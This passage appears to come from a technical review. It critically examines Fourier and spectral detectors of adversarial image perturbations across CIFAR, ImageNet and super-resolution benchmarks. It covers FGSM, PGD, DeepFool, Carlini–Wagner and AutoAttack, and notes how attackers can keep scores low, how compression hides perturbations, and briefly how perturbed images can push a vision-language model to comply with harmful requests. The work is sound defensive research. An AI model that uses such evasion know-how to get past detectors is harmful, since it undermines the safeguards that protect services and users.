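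The next table shows how these differences affect T in idealised 227 × 227 pictures whose power follows 1/f^α exactly. Each picture has a contrast of 0.4, meaning that the standard deviation of its pixel values is 0.4 times their mean. The table gives the order-2 score of each clean picture, and its score after adding flat noise with the energy fraction inferred from the peppers test for each attack.

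| Spectral slope α | T, clean | T with FGSM-strength noise | T with PGD-strength noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.136 |
| 2.5 | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.029 |

The clean picture with a slope of 2 scores higher than either attacked version of the two smoother pictures. Lowering the slope from 2.5 to 2 multiplies T by about 3.4. In this range, lowering it by one standard deviation, which is 0.33 in Koch and colleagues' natural scenes, multiplies T by about 2.3, a larger increase than PGD caused in the peppers image. Within each row, the attack raises the score. The smoothest picture has the largest proportional increase, with FGSM-strength noise multiplying its T more than tenfold, but it still has the lowest score after the attack.

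These idealised pictures probably give scores that are too high at the textured end. Reinhard and colleagues fitted their slopes only to the lower half of the frequency range, because aliasing, noise and lens blur distort the upper half. Extending the slope to the finest detail is therefore a guess, and a lens usually makes that detail weaker than the straight line predicts.

Correlations between neighbouring pixels offer a check that doesn't need a slope. If ρₕ and ρᵥ are the correlations between horizontal and vertical neighbours, the difference energy divided by the energy around the mean is approximately

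2(1 − ρₕ) + 2(1 − ρᵥ)

*A novel conservative chaos driven dynamic DNA coding for image encryption* (2022) lists such correlations for standard test pictures, because an encrypted image should have almost none. For Baboon, a close-up of a mandrill with a lot of fur, they are 0.867 and 0.832, which gives 0.60. For Peppers, a different photograph from MATLAB's, they are 0.954 and 0.965, which gives 0.16. The clean Baboon is thus 3.7 times as rough as the clean Peppers, nearly the same factor by which FGSM raised the order-2 score. (The figures deserve some caution. The same list gives an all-black picture a correlation of 0.58, although a constant image has no defined correlation.)

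If both images had a contrast of 0.4, T would be 0.083 for Baboon and 0.022 for Peppers. MATLAB's peppers image scored 0.0445 after PGD, so a threshold low enough to detect that attack would then also flag the clean Baboon image.

T also varies with contrast, because it equals the roughness around the mean multiplied by the share of the image's energy that isn't in the mean brightness. For a contrast c, that share is c²/(1 + c²), which is 4% for a hazy scene with a contrast of 0.2 and 39% for a harshly lit one with a contrast of 0.8. If both scenes had the same spectral slope, the harshly lit one would have ten times the T of the hazy one. This is a serious weakness, because van der Schaaf found that an image's contrast gives more information about its spectrum than the spectral slope does. Subtracting the mean before dividing would remove the dependence on mean brightness, but the same noise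 would still stand out more in a low-contrast picture.

### Choosing a threshold from clean images

Corbino proposes setting the threshold from clean images alone. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, computes T for a collection of clean images and puts the threshold at the matching quantile. With 1,000 images and a target of 2%, the threshold goes just below the 20 highest scores. The procedure is sensible, but the paper doesn't carry it out, so it reports no false-alarm rate, detection rate or AUC.

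*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same rule for a detector that counts suspicious features inside a model that handles both images and text. It leaves attacked images out for the good reason that nobody knows in advance which attacks will arrive. It also states that the rule ensures the detector flags at most the chosen fraction of clean images, which is true of the collection used to set the threshold but only approximately true of new images. With 1,000 images in that collection and a target of 2%, sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 1% and 3%.

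The error is larger when the new images are of a different kind. Suppose an operator sets the threshold using product photographs, with slopes near 2.75, and the service then starts to receive landscapes, with slopes near 2. The false-alarm rate could rise from 2% to well over half without any attacks. Setting the threshold using landscapes would avoid these false alarms, but for the idealised pictures the threshold would have to be above 0.115, the score of an average landscape. It would then miss every attack on the two smoother pictures, including FGSM at 16/255.

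The quantile rule controls only the false alarms. The detection rate depends on how far attacks raise T compared with the spread of T among clean images, and for a mixed collection of photographs that spread looks too wide to detect PGD. The detector has a better chance when the images are all alike. The faces that Koch and colleagues measured had a standard deviation in slope of only 0.15, less than half that of the natural scenes, and were also the smoothest photographs. A service that receives only passport-style portraits, taken under similar lighting, might be able to use a low threshold with few false alarms, but nobody has tested this with T.

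Higher orders may not improve detection. Corbino reports that the margin grows with every increase in order, but the clean peppers' score also rose by 15% between orders 2 and 8. A clean picture with more fine detail would gain more, up to the 44% that flat noise gains, so the threshold would have to rise too. We would need to score many clean images, not just one, to tell whether order 8 separates clean from attacked images better than order 2.

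T also adds up brightness differences without regard to where they are, which discards some evidence that would help to tell noise from texture. Corbino maps these differences in the peppers image and shows that they lie mainly along the edges of the vegetables, while FGSM adds a nearly even layer over the whole picture. Because T ignores location, fur in half of a photograph can produce the same score as faint noise everywhere. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) assumes that perturbations differ from natural images in spatial distribution as well as frequency, and argues that a detector should analyse both. A simple first step would be to compute the difference energy only in the smoothest patches of an image, where a photograph contributes little and an attack contributes as much as it does elsewhere.

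Greyscale conversion also loses evidence. If the signs in the three colour channels are independent, the conversion cancels more than half of the noise energy. Corbino suggests computing T separately for each channel and learning how to combine the results, which would keep that energy but mean the detector needs training. Corbino also concedes that an attacker who knows about T can keep it close to its clean value, though the attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation budget.

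## SpectralDefense on CIFAR images

The formula for T fixes the weight of each frequency in advance. Harder and colleagues instead trained a classifier on attacked and clean images to learn the weights. Like T, the simpler of their two SpectralDefense detectors needs only the image, without access to the network under attack.

Harder and colleagues began with a VGG-16 network that classified 83.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and discarded the images it got wrong. They attacked the rest with five methods, using the default settings of the Foolbox software library. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a budget of ε = 0.03. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, were minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. FGSM succeeded on 95.9% of the images and the other four on all of them. The researchers kept only the successful attacks and matched each with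 its clean original, which left about 8,000 pairs.

The detector takes the Fourier transform of each colour channel and lists the magnitudes, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. (Only 1,542 of them are distinct, because the transform of a real image mirrors itself.) Logistic regression then gives each magnitude mⱼ a weight wⱼ and computes

score = b + Σ wⱼmⱼ

where b is a constant. Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on 80% of the data, without tuning any settings, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and also tried a version that uses the phases of the coefficients instead of the magnitudes.

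| Attack | Magnitudes, CIFAR-10: AUC | Magnitudes, CIFAR-10: accuracy | Magnitudes, CIFAR-100: AUC | Phases, CIFAR-10: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 52.3% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 52.8% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 59.0% | 62.3% | 50.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.1% | 54.7% | 54.8% | 50.5% |

The magnitudes reveal the three sign-based attacks very well but barely reveal the two minimum-norm attacks. The phases are nearly useless for detecting any of the five.

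### Why magnitudes work and phases don't

The phase of a coefficient gives the position of a stripe pattern. Because the subject of a photograph can be anywhere in the frame, every phase is about equally common across many photographs. Suppose a coefficient has magnitude 10 and the attack adds noise of magnitude 2 in a random direction. The phase turns by at most 12 degrees, equally often either way, so every phase remains about equally common, but the squared magnitude rises on average from 100 to 104.

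This explains why a weighted sum of individual phases fails, but the phases might still contain evidence when taken together. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports better results from both magnitudes and phases with a neural network that can learn how the colour channels vary together.

### What training adds to an energy threshold

The magnitude of a single Fourier coefficient is weak evidence of an attack. In the idealised 32-pixel photograph from the first section, noise of about this size adds roughly 8 to 16% to the power at the highest frequencies, and so 4 to 8% to the magnitude. But even among pictures with the same average spectrum, the magnitude of one coefficient typically varies by about half its mean, so the attack shifts it by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 53%. If 1,000 magnitudes varied independently,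 their average would shift by about 3.2 of its own standard deviations, which would give an AUC of about 99%.

Magnitudes in real photographs don't vary independently, since fur or gravel raises many of them at once. This is the difficulty that T runs into, and learned weights can get round part of it because some can be negative. Take two neighbouring frequency bands whose strengths each vary between clean photographs with a standard deviation of 10 units. They vary almost in step, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1. If an attack adds 3 units to the higher band and 1 to the lower, a threshold on the higher band has an AUC of 58%. A threshold on the difference has an AUC of 92%, because the subtraction removes most of the variation in texture. (The numbers are invented, and Harder and colleagues do not report which weights their detector learned.)

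Their comparison of classifiers on FGSM images partly fits this explanation. Logistic regression was 98.1% accurate, while a method that compares each spectrum with the most similar ones in the training data was only 72.5% accurate. Whole spectra probably differ mostly because the photographs differ, so an attacked image may resemble its own clean original more than any other attacked image.

A decision tree, which tests one magnitude at a time against a threshold, reached 95.2%, better than the idealised calculation would suggest. FGSM must therefore have stood out much more at some frequencies than flat noise would in the idealised photograph. CIFAR-10 images may have less fine detail than a 1/f² spectrum implies, or the noise may peak at particular frequencies, for example because pooling can leave a grid pattern in the gradient.

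### Is the signal at middle frequencies?

Harder and colleagues trained detectors on bands of the transform's indices to find out which frequencies mattered. They concluded that adversarial attacks are a "mid-frequency issue", because detectors trained on the middle two bands did far better than those trained on the outer two. The table adds the frequencies each band would contain if the transform were in its usual order, with frequency zero at index 0.

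| Index band (upper limit excluded) | Cycles per image in the usual order | AUC, BIM | AUC, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0 up to 7 | 53.8% | 50.3% |
| 8–16 | 8 up to 15 | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| 16–24 | 16 down to 9 | 98.5% | 62.6% |
| 24–32 | 8 down to 1 | 59.0% | 50.7% |

The indices mirror each other about 16, so the middle bands would then hold the highest frequencies and the outer bands the lowest. In that case, the results would show that the detector relies on high frequencies.

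This is an inference, because the paper does not state the order used for the band test, but its formula and results support it. The formula numbers the indices from 0 to 31 without moving frequency zero to the centre, and the AUCs are nearly symmetrical about index 16. If the researchers cut square blocks from the transform, 49 of the 64 magnitudes per channel in band 8–16 also appear in band 16–24, and the outer two bands overlap just as much. An order that ran steadily from low to high frequencies would not explain why the first and last bands fail alike.

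We can't tell from symmetry alone whether the middle indices hold high or low frequencies. The paper's plots have high frequencies in the corners, so the researchers moved frequency zero to the centre for display. If they cut the bands from that version, indices 8 to 24 would hold the low frequencies, and BIM would be almost undetectable at high ones. That is hard to believe, since the same plots show the attacks changing the high-frequency corners most visibly. The photograph also has so much power at low frequencies that noise of this size would add at most a few per cent there.

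*Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz's doctoral dissertation from the same group, reprints these AUCs and adds results for AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The AUCs for the four bands are 68.5%, 99.9%, 99.9% and 76.8%, again nearly symmetrical. Lorenz keeps the mid-frequency interpretation.

We can't tell from either interpretation where the attack puts its energy, since even noise with a flat spectrum stands out only at frequencies where photographs have little energy. The band test is therefore compatible with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured, although Harder and colleagues cite that work to support the mid-frequency claim.

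Including the low frequencies can make detection worse. For BIM, using indices 0 to 16 gave an AUC of 92.8%, compared with 98.0% for indices 8 to 16 alone. Low-frequency magnitudes are large and vary a lot between photographs, which may have made it harder for an untuned logistic regression to find good weights.

### Feature maps for minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function, moves the image towards the nearest point where the label would change, and repeats this until it does. Carlini–Wagner minimises

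‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the correct class is ahead of its closest rival and is zero once the rival has caught up. The attack searches for the smallest c that still changes the label. Neither method has any reason to use up a pixel budget, as FGSM does, so both leave much less noise in the spectrum.

An attack must change the network's output enough to give another label, however small the change to the pixels. Harder and colleagues therefore looked for evidence inside the network. They passed each image through VGG-16, took the Fourier transforms of the feature maps (the grids of values that each layer produces) and again trained a classifier on the magnitudes or phases. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 62.1% in the first layers to 94.8% in the last with magnitudes, and from 52.2% to 94.2% with phases. BIM was easy to detect from magnitudes at every depth,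 with an AUC of at least 97.5%.

The final detectors use six layers spread through the network. Harder and colleagues compared them with two established detectors that also use the network's internal values. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector examines how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours grow from one neighbour to the next. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the data. The table gives the AUCs.

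| Detector | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-map magnitudes | 80.3% | 77.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Feature-map phases | 92.2% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| LID | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 84.6% | 95.3% | 94.7% |

Phases were best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 magnitudes did better than phases and Mahalanobis did best of all. For these two attacks on CIFAR-100, Harder and colleagues used only the last activation layer and replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose the settings to suit it. (They also tuned the Mahalanobis detector separately for each attack.)

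These results say little about the frequencies in the attacked image. In the last layers of this VGG-16, the feature maps are only 2 × 2 or 1 × 1. If the four values of a 2 × 2 map are p and q in the top row and r and s in the bottom row, its Fourier coefficients are

p + q + r + s, p − q + r − s, p + q − r − s and p − q − r + s

All four are real numbers, so each phase is 0 or 180 degrees and gives only the sign of a sum or difference. At this depth, the detector compares the strengths of a few activations, and its evidence more likely comes from the attack's effect on the network's decision than from fine detail in the pixels.

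The choice of clean images may also make the feature-map detectors look more accurate than they are. The researchers removed the 17% of images that VGG-16 misclassified, which would have included many of the naturally ambiguous images that lie close to a boundary between two classes. A minimum-norm attack also leaves an image close to a boundary, so the detectors might raise more false alarms on ambiguous clean images, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

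In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) applied the feature-map magnitude detector to WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. With logistic regression, the detector scored 99.0% on FGSM and 96.7% on PGD, but only 54.4% on DeepFool and 53.3% on Carlini–Wagner, about what guessing would give.

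Lorenz's dissertation reports much better results for the same type of network. Logistic regression on the last layer alone detected DeepFool with an AUC of 93.7% and Carlini–Wagner with an AUC of 91.5%. In a comparison of two such networks, the one with 96% test accuracy gave AUCs for DeepFool of 77% at the first layer and 94.5% at the last layer examined. The one with 87% accuracy gave 58% and 82.9%. The 2022 network also had 87% accuracy, so a weaker network and a poor choice of layers could explain its near-chance scores, although the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways.

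### Detecting an attack absent from the training data

The input-magnitude detector works almost as well when the training and test attacks differ, provided both are sign-based. On CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM images and got AUCs of 97.3% on BIM and 97.5% on PGD. Training on BIM gave 99.8% on FGSM, slightly better than training on FGSM. The Mahalanobis detector trained on BIM had an AUC of 20% on FGSM, meaning it rated the clean image as more likely to be adversarial in four out of five comparisons.

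This is useful for a defender, but the three attacks are closely related, and here they used the same budget against the same VGG-16. A detector trained on one should therefore detect the others easily.

The input-magnitude detector stayed close to chance when trained on either DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner and tested on the other, with AUCs of 55.3% and 59.3%. The feature-map phase detector reached AUCs of 90.1% and 90.9%. The feature-map magnitude detector was inconsistent, with an AUC of 76.9% when trained on DeepFool but only 33.1% when trained on Carlini–Wagner. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer between the sign-based and minimum-norm groups, and they left detector-aware attacks as an open question.

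### How many alarms would be correct?

For FGSM on CIFAR-10, the input-magnitude detector had a recall of 98.5%, meaning that it flagged 98.5% of the attacked images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were really attacked, was 97.7%. Because the test set was balanced, these two figures give the false-alarm rate:

98.5% × (2.3 / 97.7) ≈ 2.3%

For PGD, the recall of 93.3% and precision of 93.8% imply a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

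Now suppose that FGSM has altered one image in 1,000. In a million images, the detector flags 985 of the 1,000 attacked images and 2.3% of the 999,000 clean ones, or about 23,000. Only about 4% of the roughly 24,000 alarms are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other attack rates.

| Share of images attacked | Correct alarms, FGSM | Correct alarms, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the published test) | 97.7% | 93.8% |
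| 1 in 10 | 82% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1.5% |

The detector could still serve as a first filter, though rejecting every image it flags would be much harder to justify. At the lowest attack rate, a flagged image is about 40 times as likely to be an FGSM image as one picked at random, so the 2.4% of images it flags could go to a slower check.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, the published AUCs would imply that the detector catches about 79% of FGSM images at that rate, but only 42% of PGD images. These estimates are rough because they depend on the extreme tail of the clean scores. The test set had only about 1,600 clean images,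 so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one or two false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably.

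## Fourier detectors on AutoAttack, ImageNet and super-resolved images

The SpectralDefense results all come from 32×32-pixel images. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) applied the same Fourier magnitudes to a stronger attack and to full-size ImageNet photographs.

### AutoAttack at five budgets

AutoAttack runs four attacks and passes an image to the next one only if the previous one failed. The first two are versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square, is a random search that needs no gradient. PGD almost always succeeds against an unprotected network at 8/255, so nearly all the "AutoAttack" images in this test are probably PGD images.

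Logistic regression on the Fourier magnitudes detected some attacks on CIFAR-10 much better than others. Its F1 scores were 94% and 91% for the two PGD versions, but only 60% for FAB and 64% for Square, compared with about 50% for guessing.

For the main test, the researchers attacked 1,500 images from each dataset and used 80% of them for training. Their best detector on the input magnitudes was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. They report F1 scores and the share of attacks missed, but no false-alarm rates. If the test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the detector catches a share r of the attacks, the missing figure is

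false-alarm rate = 2r/F1 − r − 1

The table uses this formula for the false alarms.

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | CIFAR-10: missed | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack succeeds | ImageNet: missed | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 13% | 100% | 8.7% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 28% | 100% | 28.0% | 67% |
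| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 41% | 99.9% | 43.7% | 55% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 41% | 96.9% | 42.0% | 55% |

The 99.3% "detection accuracy" on ImageNet in the paper's abstract is the share of attacks that the detector caught. The detector also flagged more than a quarter of the clean photographs, so it classified about 85% of all the photographs correctly. At 2/255, it flagged 72% of the attacked photographs and 67% of the clean ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Too little training data may be part of the problem, since a 224-pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 magnitudes and the detector learned from only 1,200 attacked examples.

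The ImageNet detector did better with access to the network's feature maps. At 8/255 it missed 1.3% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At 1/255 these figures rose to 31% and 35%. On CIFAR-10, the early layers worked best for PGD, with F1 scores of 93–96% compared with about 68% in the last layers. Harder and colleagues had found the reverse for DeepFool. Early layers probably work better for PGD because their feature maps still have the image's full resolution and so preserve the fine noise that PGD adds.

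(The paper's comparison with older detectors is less convincing. LID and Mahalanobis both had F1 scores of around 50% on CIFAR-10, although the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 98.6% for PGD in Harder and colleagues' tests. Their settings may not have suited the new network.)

### Why faint attacks still work on ImageNet

A CIFAR-10 attacker who lowers the budget to escape detection soon stops fooling the classifier, but on ImageNet a lower budget hardly reduces the attack's success. Attacks with a budget of 1/255 fooled the network 99.9% of the time. This budget changes each pixel value by one brightness level, a change that is kept when the image is saved in an 8-bit format.

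Lorenz and colleagues left the reason as an open question, but results in their 2022 follow-up help to answer it. At 0.5/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 23% of CIFAR-10 images, 39% of CIFAR-100 images and 93% of ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels. These images are all the same size, so size can't explain the difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and a small change is often enough to switch the classifier's prediction from one breed of dog to another.

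However, image size also affects the success rate. Against networks trained to sort photographs of faces into four hair colours, attacks with the same budget succeeded on 11% of images at 32 pixels, 28% at 64 and 62% at 128. This agrees with the linear model in the first section, where every extra pixel value adds a little to the change in the output.

### The dispute over AutoAttack as a benchmark

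RobustBench publicly ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, most often on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The follow-up argues that this setting is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector catches almost all the attacked images. It also argues that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones, where gradient-based attacks become easier to detect.

The evidence for the second claim is good at 8/255. On ImageNet images of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, the random forest missed 11%, 4.3% and 0.7% of AutoAttack images. The false-alarm rate, calculated with the formula above, stayed between 33% and 39%, so the detector didn't improve just by flagging more images. A 128-pixel image has 16 times as many Fourier coefficients as a 32-pixel one, which gives the detector more evidence to combine. At 1/255, though, the F1 score was between 47% and 52% at all three sizes. Detection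 of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images also stayed near chance as image size increased.

The first claim rests on a measure that ignores false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses, so a detector that flagged every image would reduce the measure to zero. The random forest came close to doing this with Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-100. It missed only 10% of the attacks, but its F1 score of 64% implies that it also flagged about 90% of the clean images.

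*RobustBench* (2020) describes the benchmark's purpose differently, as measuring a classifier's robustness as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. The benchmark uses AutoAttack because it had exposed overestimated robustness in almost all the published defences tested, and it also invites attacks tailored to particular models. A classifier that changes its answer after a perturbation of 8/255 isn't robust to perturbations of that size, even if a separate detector would have noticed the change. Whether such an attack would get past a service protected by a detector is a separate question, and the detection results give reason to doubt that it would.

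### Minimum-norm attacks on larger photographs

*Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* reports 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, but about 50% for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. These figures differ in both attack and dataset, but the full results show the effect of each separately.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full detector | ImageNet, magnitudes only | ImageNet, full detector |
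|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 72.6% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.6% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

FGSM and PGD, both with a budget of 0.03, remained easy to detect on 299-pixel photographs. The minimum-norm attacks were already hard to detect on CIFAR-10 and became undetectable on ImageNet.

The full detector is a convolutional network that takes as input the magnitudes, the phases and a map of local entropy, which measures how random the pixels are in each small neighbourhood. On ImageNet, the entropy map alone detected FGSM with 95.6% accuracy, better than the magnitudes. The entropy map shows where in the picture the randomness is, which a Fourier magnitude does not.

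Shah, Raval and their co-authors attribute the failures to the size of the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack on a larger image can spread its change over more pixels. If DeepFool needed the same ℓ2 norm on both datasets, the typical change per value would be about nine times smaller on the 299-pixel images, because they have 87 times as many values.

Their measurements are less helpful than this argument. They divide the total absolute change by the total brightness and get 0.07% for FGSM on ImageNet, but a change of 0.03 to nearly every value should give about 6% in a picture of medium brightness. Their signal-to-noise figures for ten sample images also imply a typical change of 0.029, so the percentages are probably wrong by a large factor. The ImageNet experiment was also small, with 1,000 original photographs split between training and testing. A larger training set might reveal some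 of the fainter attacks.

### FeatureLens and its nine spectral features

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results for Carlini–Wagner. The method reduces each image to 51 numbers and trains a small classifier on them. Nine of the numbers describe the Fourier spectrum, including its entropy and the shares of energy in low, middle and high bands. Another 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Two measure edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

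They tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. With 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images per attack, the version based on XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had accuracies between 99.5% and 99.85%. When the training and test attacks differed, its average accuracy was about 95% and its average AUC 99.4%. The gap between these figures suggests that the detector still ranked the images well but that a threshold set on one attack was wrong for another. After training on Carlini–Wagner, for example, it had an AUC of 99.25% on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 89.8%.

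It's hard to say how much of this comes from the nine spectral features. The middle-frequency share and the spectral entropy were among the features that reduced the classifier's training error most. But such rankings only show which features the classifier used. It might have done nearly as well with others, since brightness changes between neighbouring pixels also measure fine detail. Removing the 14 lowest-ranked features lowered performance by about 5%, so even those were useful together. To measure the contribution of the spectral features directly, one detector would have to be trained on those nine alone and another on the remaining 42.

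Yang and colleagues also offer two theorems to explain why the features separate clean from attacked images, but they prove very little. The first is that the total squared change in all 51 features is at least as large as the squared change in two of them. This is true of any list of numbers, and the changes in those two features could be zero. The second is that a plane can separate a clean image from its own attacked version. This is true of any two different points, but a detector needs one boundary that works for thousands of images.

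The accuracy of 99.7% on Carlini–Wagner is difficult to reconcile with the near-chance results on ImageNet above. The attack may have been stronger, or the other features may have captured information that Fourier magnitudes miss. The clean and attacked images may also have differed in some incidental way, such as how they were resized or saved, which would explain why all four attacks were almost equally easy to detect. In a further test, on images perturbed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, accuracy was only 86.8% at a budget of 16/255. Carlini–Wagner noise is normally much fainter than that, so a detector that responds to noise should have caught it less often.

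### Clean images with artificial detail

Super-resolution software enlarges a small picture and fills in plausible fine detail, so its clean outputs are rich in high frequencies, which makes them a hard case for a spectral detector. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, studied an attack hidden in the weights of the super-resolution network. The attacker trains the network to produce good-looking pictures that a later classifier mislabels, for instance calling war planes trailer trucks, without adding an FGSM or PGD perturbation to the image.

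The detector converts each output to greyscale, averages its power spectrum in 256 rings around frequency zero and passes the averages to XGBoost. The researchers tested it on the super-resolution networks SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR. They also tested the magnitude detector from SpectralDefense. The table gives AUCs.

| Network under test | Ring averages, trained on the same network | Magnitudes, trained on the same network | Ring averages, trained on the other two | Magnitudes, trained on the other two |
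|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 92.6% | 95.4% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| EDSR | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| SwinIR | 99.7% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 84.4% |

When SRCNN was left out of the training, the ring detector labelled all of its attacked outputs as clean. This happened because attacked outputs of EDSR and SwinIR had much more power than clean ones at the highest frequencies, while attacked outputs of SRCNN had less than clean ones at most of those frequencies. A rule that flags extra high-frequency power would therefore have failed on SRCNN at any threshold. Training on all three networks raised the AUC for SRCNN to 93.4%, so its spectrum does contain evidence of the attack, but that evidence differs from what appears in the spectra of EDSR and SwinIR.

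Reid and colleagues contrast the high-frequency evidence for EDSR and SwinIR with the middle frequencies that Harder and colleagues reported for ordinary attacks. That contrast is doubtful, because the "middle" indices in the earlier work probably corresponded to the highest frequencies. It's also unclear whether the detector recognises attacks in general or only the networks used in the test. Retraining a clean network from a different random start might also shift its spectrum.

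### Sharpening and sensor noise

Sharpening a photograph raises the same frequencies as super-resolution. The usual method blurs a copy of the image x, takes the difference and adds a multiple a of it back:

sharpened image = x + a · (x − blurred x)

At frequencies that the blur removes completely, sharpening multiplies the amplitude by 1 + a, so a = 1 quadruples the power. Even a = 0.05 raises the power by 10%, about as much as noise of 8/255 does at the top of the idealised 32-pixel spectrum. But sharpening barely changes a flat sky, while an attack adds noise there too, so a detector that examines regions separately could tell the two apart.

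Sensor noise is harder to separate from an attack because it also covers the whole image and can have the same flat spectrum. A trained detector would have to rely on subtler clues, such as the grid patterns that pooling and strides can leave in the input gradient.

*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* lists false alarms from harmless noise and compression as a limitation of its detector. Even on ordinary test images, the detector's precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of 6% for CIFAR-10 and 12% for ImageNet. The paper proposes adding noisy and compressed images to the training data with the label "clean", and the detector's scores changed little when the researchers did so. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) similarly adds one faintly noisy copy of every clean image. This should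 work for the kinds of noise in the training data, but an operator can't collect images from every camera and editing program in advance.

Detectors that don't measure Fourier energy vary in how well they handle noisy or compressed images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR images with added Gaussian noise. A method in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) almost always wrongly flagged genuine photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs.

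### Compression and resizing after the attack

Most online services compress and resize pictures, which can remove the evidence before detection. With its standard brightness table, JPEG rounds the highest-frequency coefficient in each 8 × 8 block to a multiple of 99 at quality 50 and of 20 at quality 90, for pixel values from 0 to 255. In a greyscale image, independent changes of ±8 levels to each pixel give this coefficient a typical size of 8. If the photograph contributes almost nothing to the coefficient, JPEG rounds the noise to zero unless it exceeds half a step, which is 49.5 at quality 50 and 10 at quality 90.

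At quality 50, the attack almost never stays visible at the highest frequency. At quality 90, it does in about 21% of blocks for ε = 8/255, in 1.2% for 4/255 and in fewer than one in a million for 2/255. Light compression can therefore hide a faint attack at this frequency but leave a strong one visible.

The attack can survive compression better than this evidence does. JPEG uses much smaller steps at low frequencies, and *Feature Distillation* (2018) found that adversarial noise was spread over all 64 of JPEG's frequencies. In its tests, FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time at quality 50. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the protection compression does give mainly to the loss of high frequencies. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026)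 tested attacks that disguise AI-generated pictures as real ones. Compression at quality 90 weakened these attacks slightly, but the detectors still generally misclassified the disguised pictures.

These experiments measure only whether the attack still works, so they don't show whether a Fourier detector would still catch it. The closest evidence on detection comes from the related task of identifying GAN-generated images. In *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images* (2020), a detector trained on uncompressed pictures performed almost at chance on pictures with JPEG qualities between 85 and 100. Separate detectors for each JPEG quality and image type were almost perfect, but choosing the right one requires knowing the picture's quality and type.

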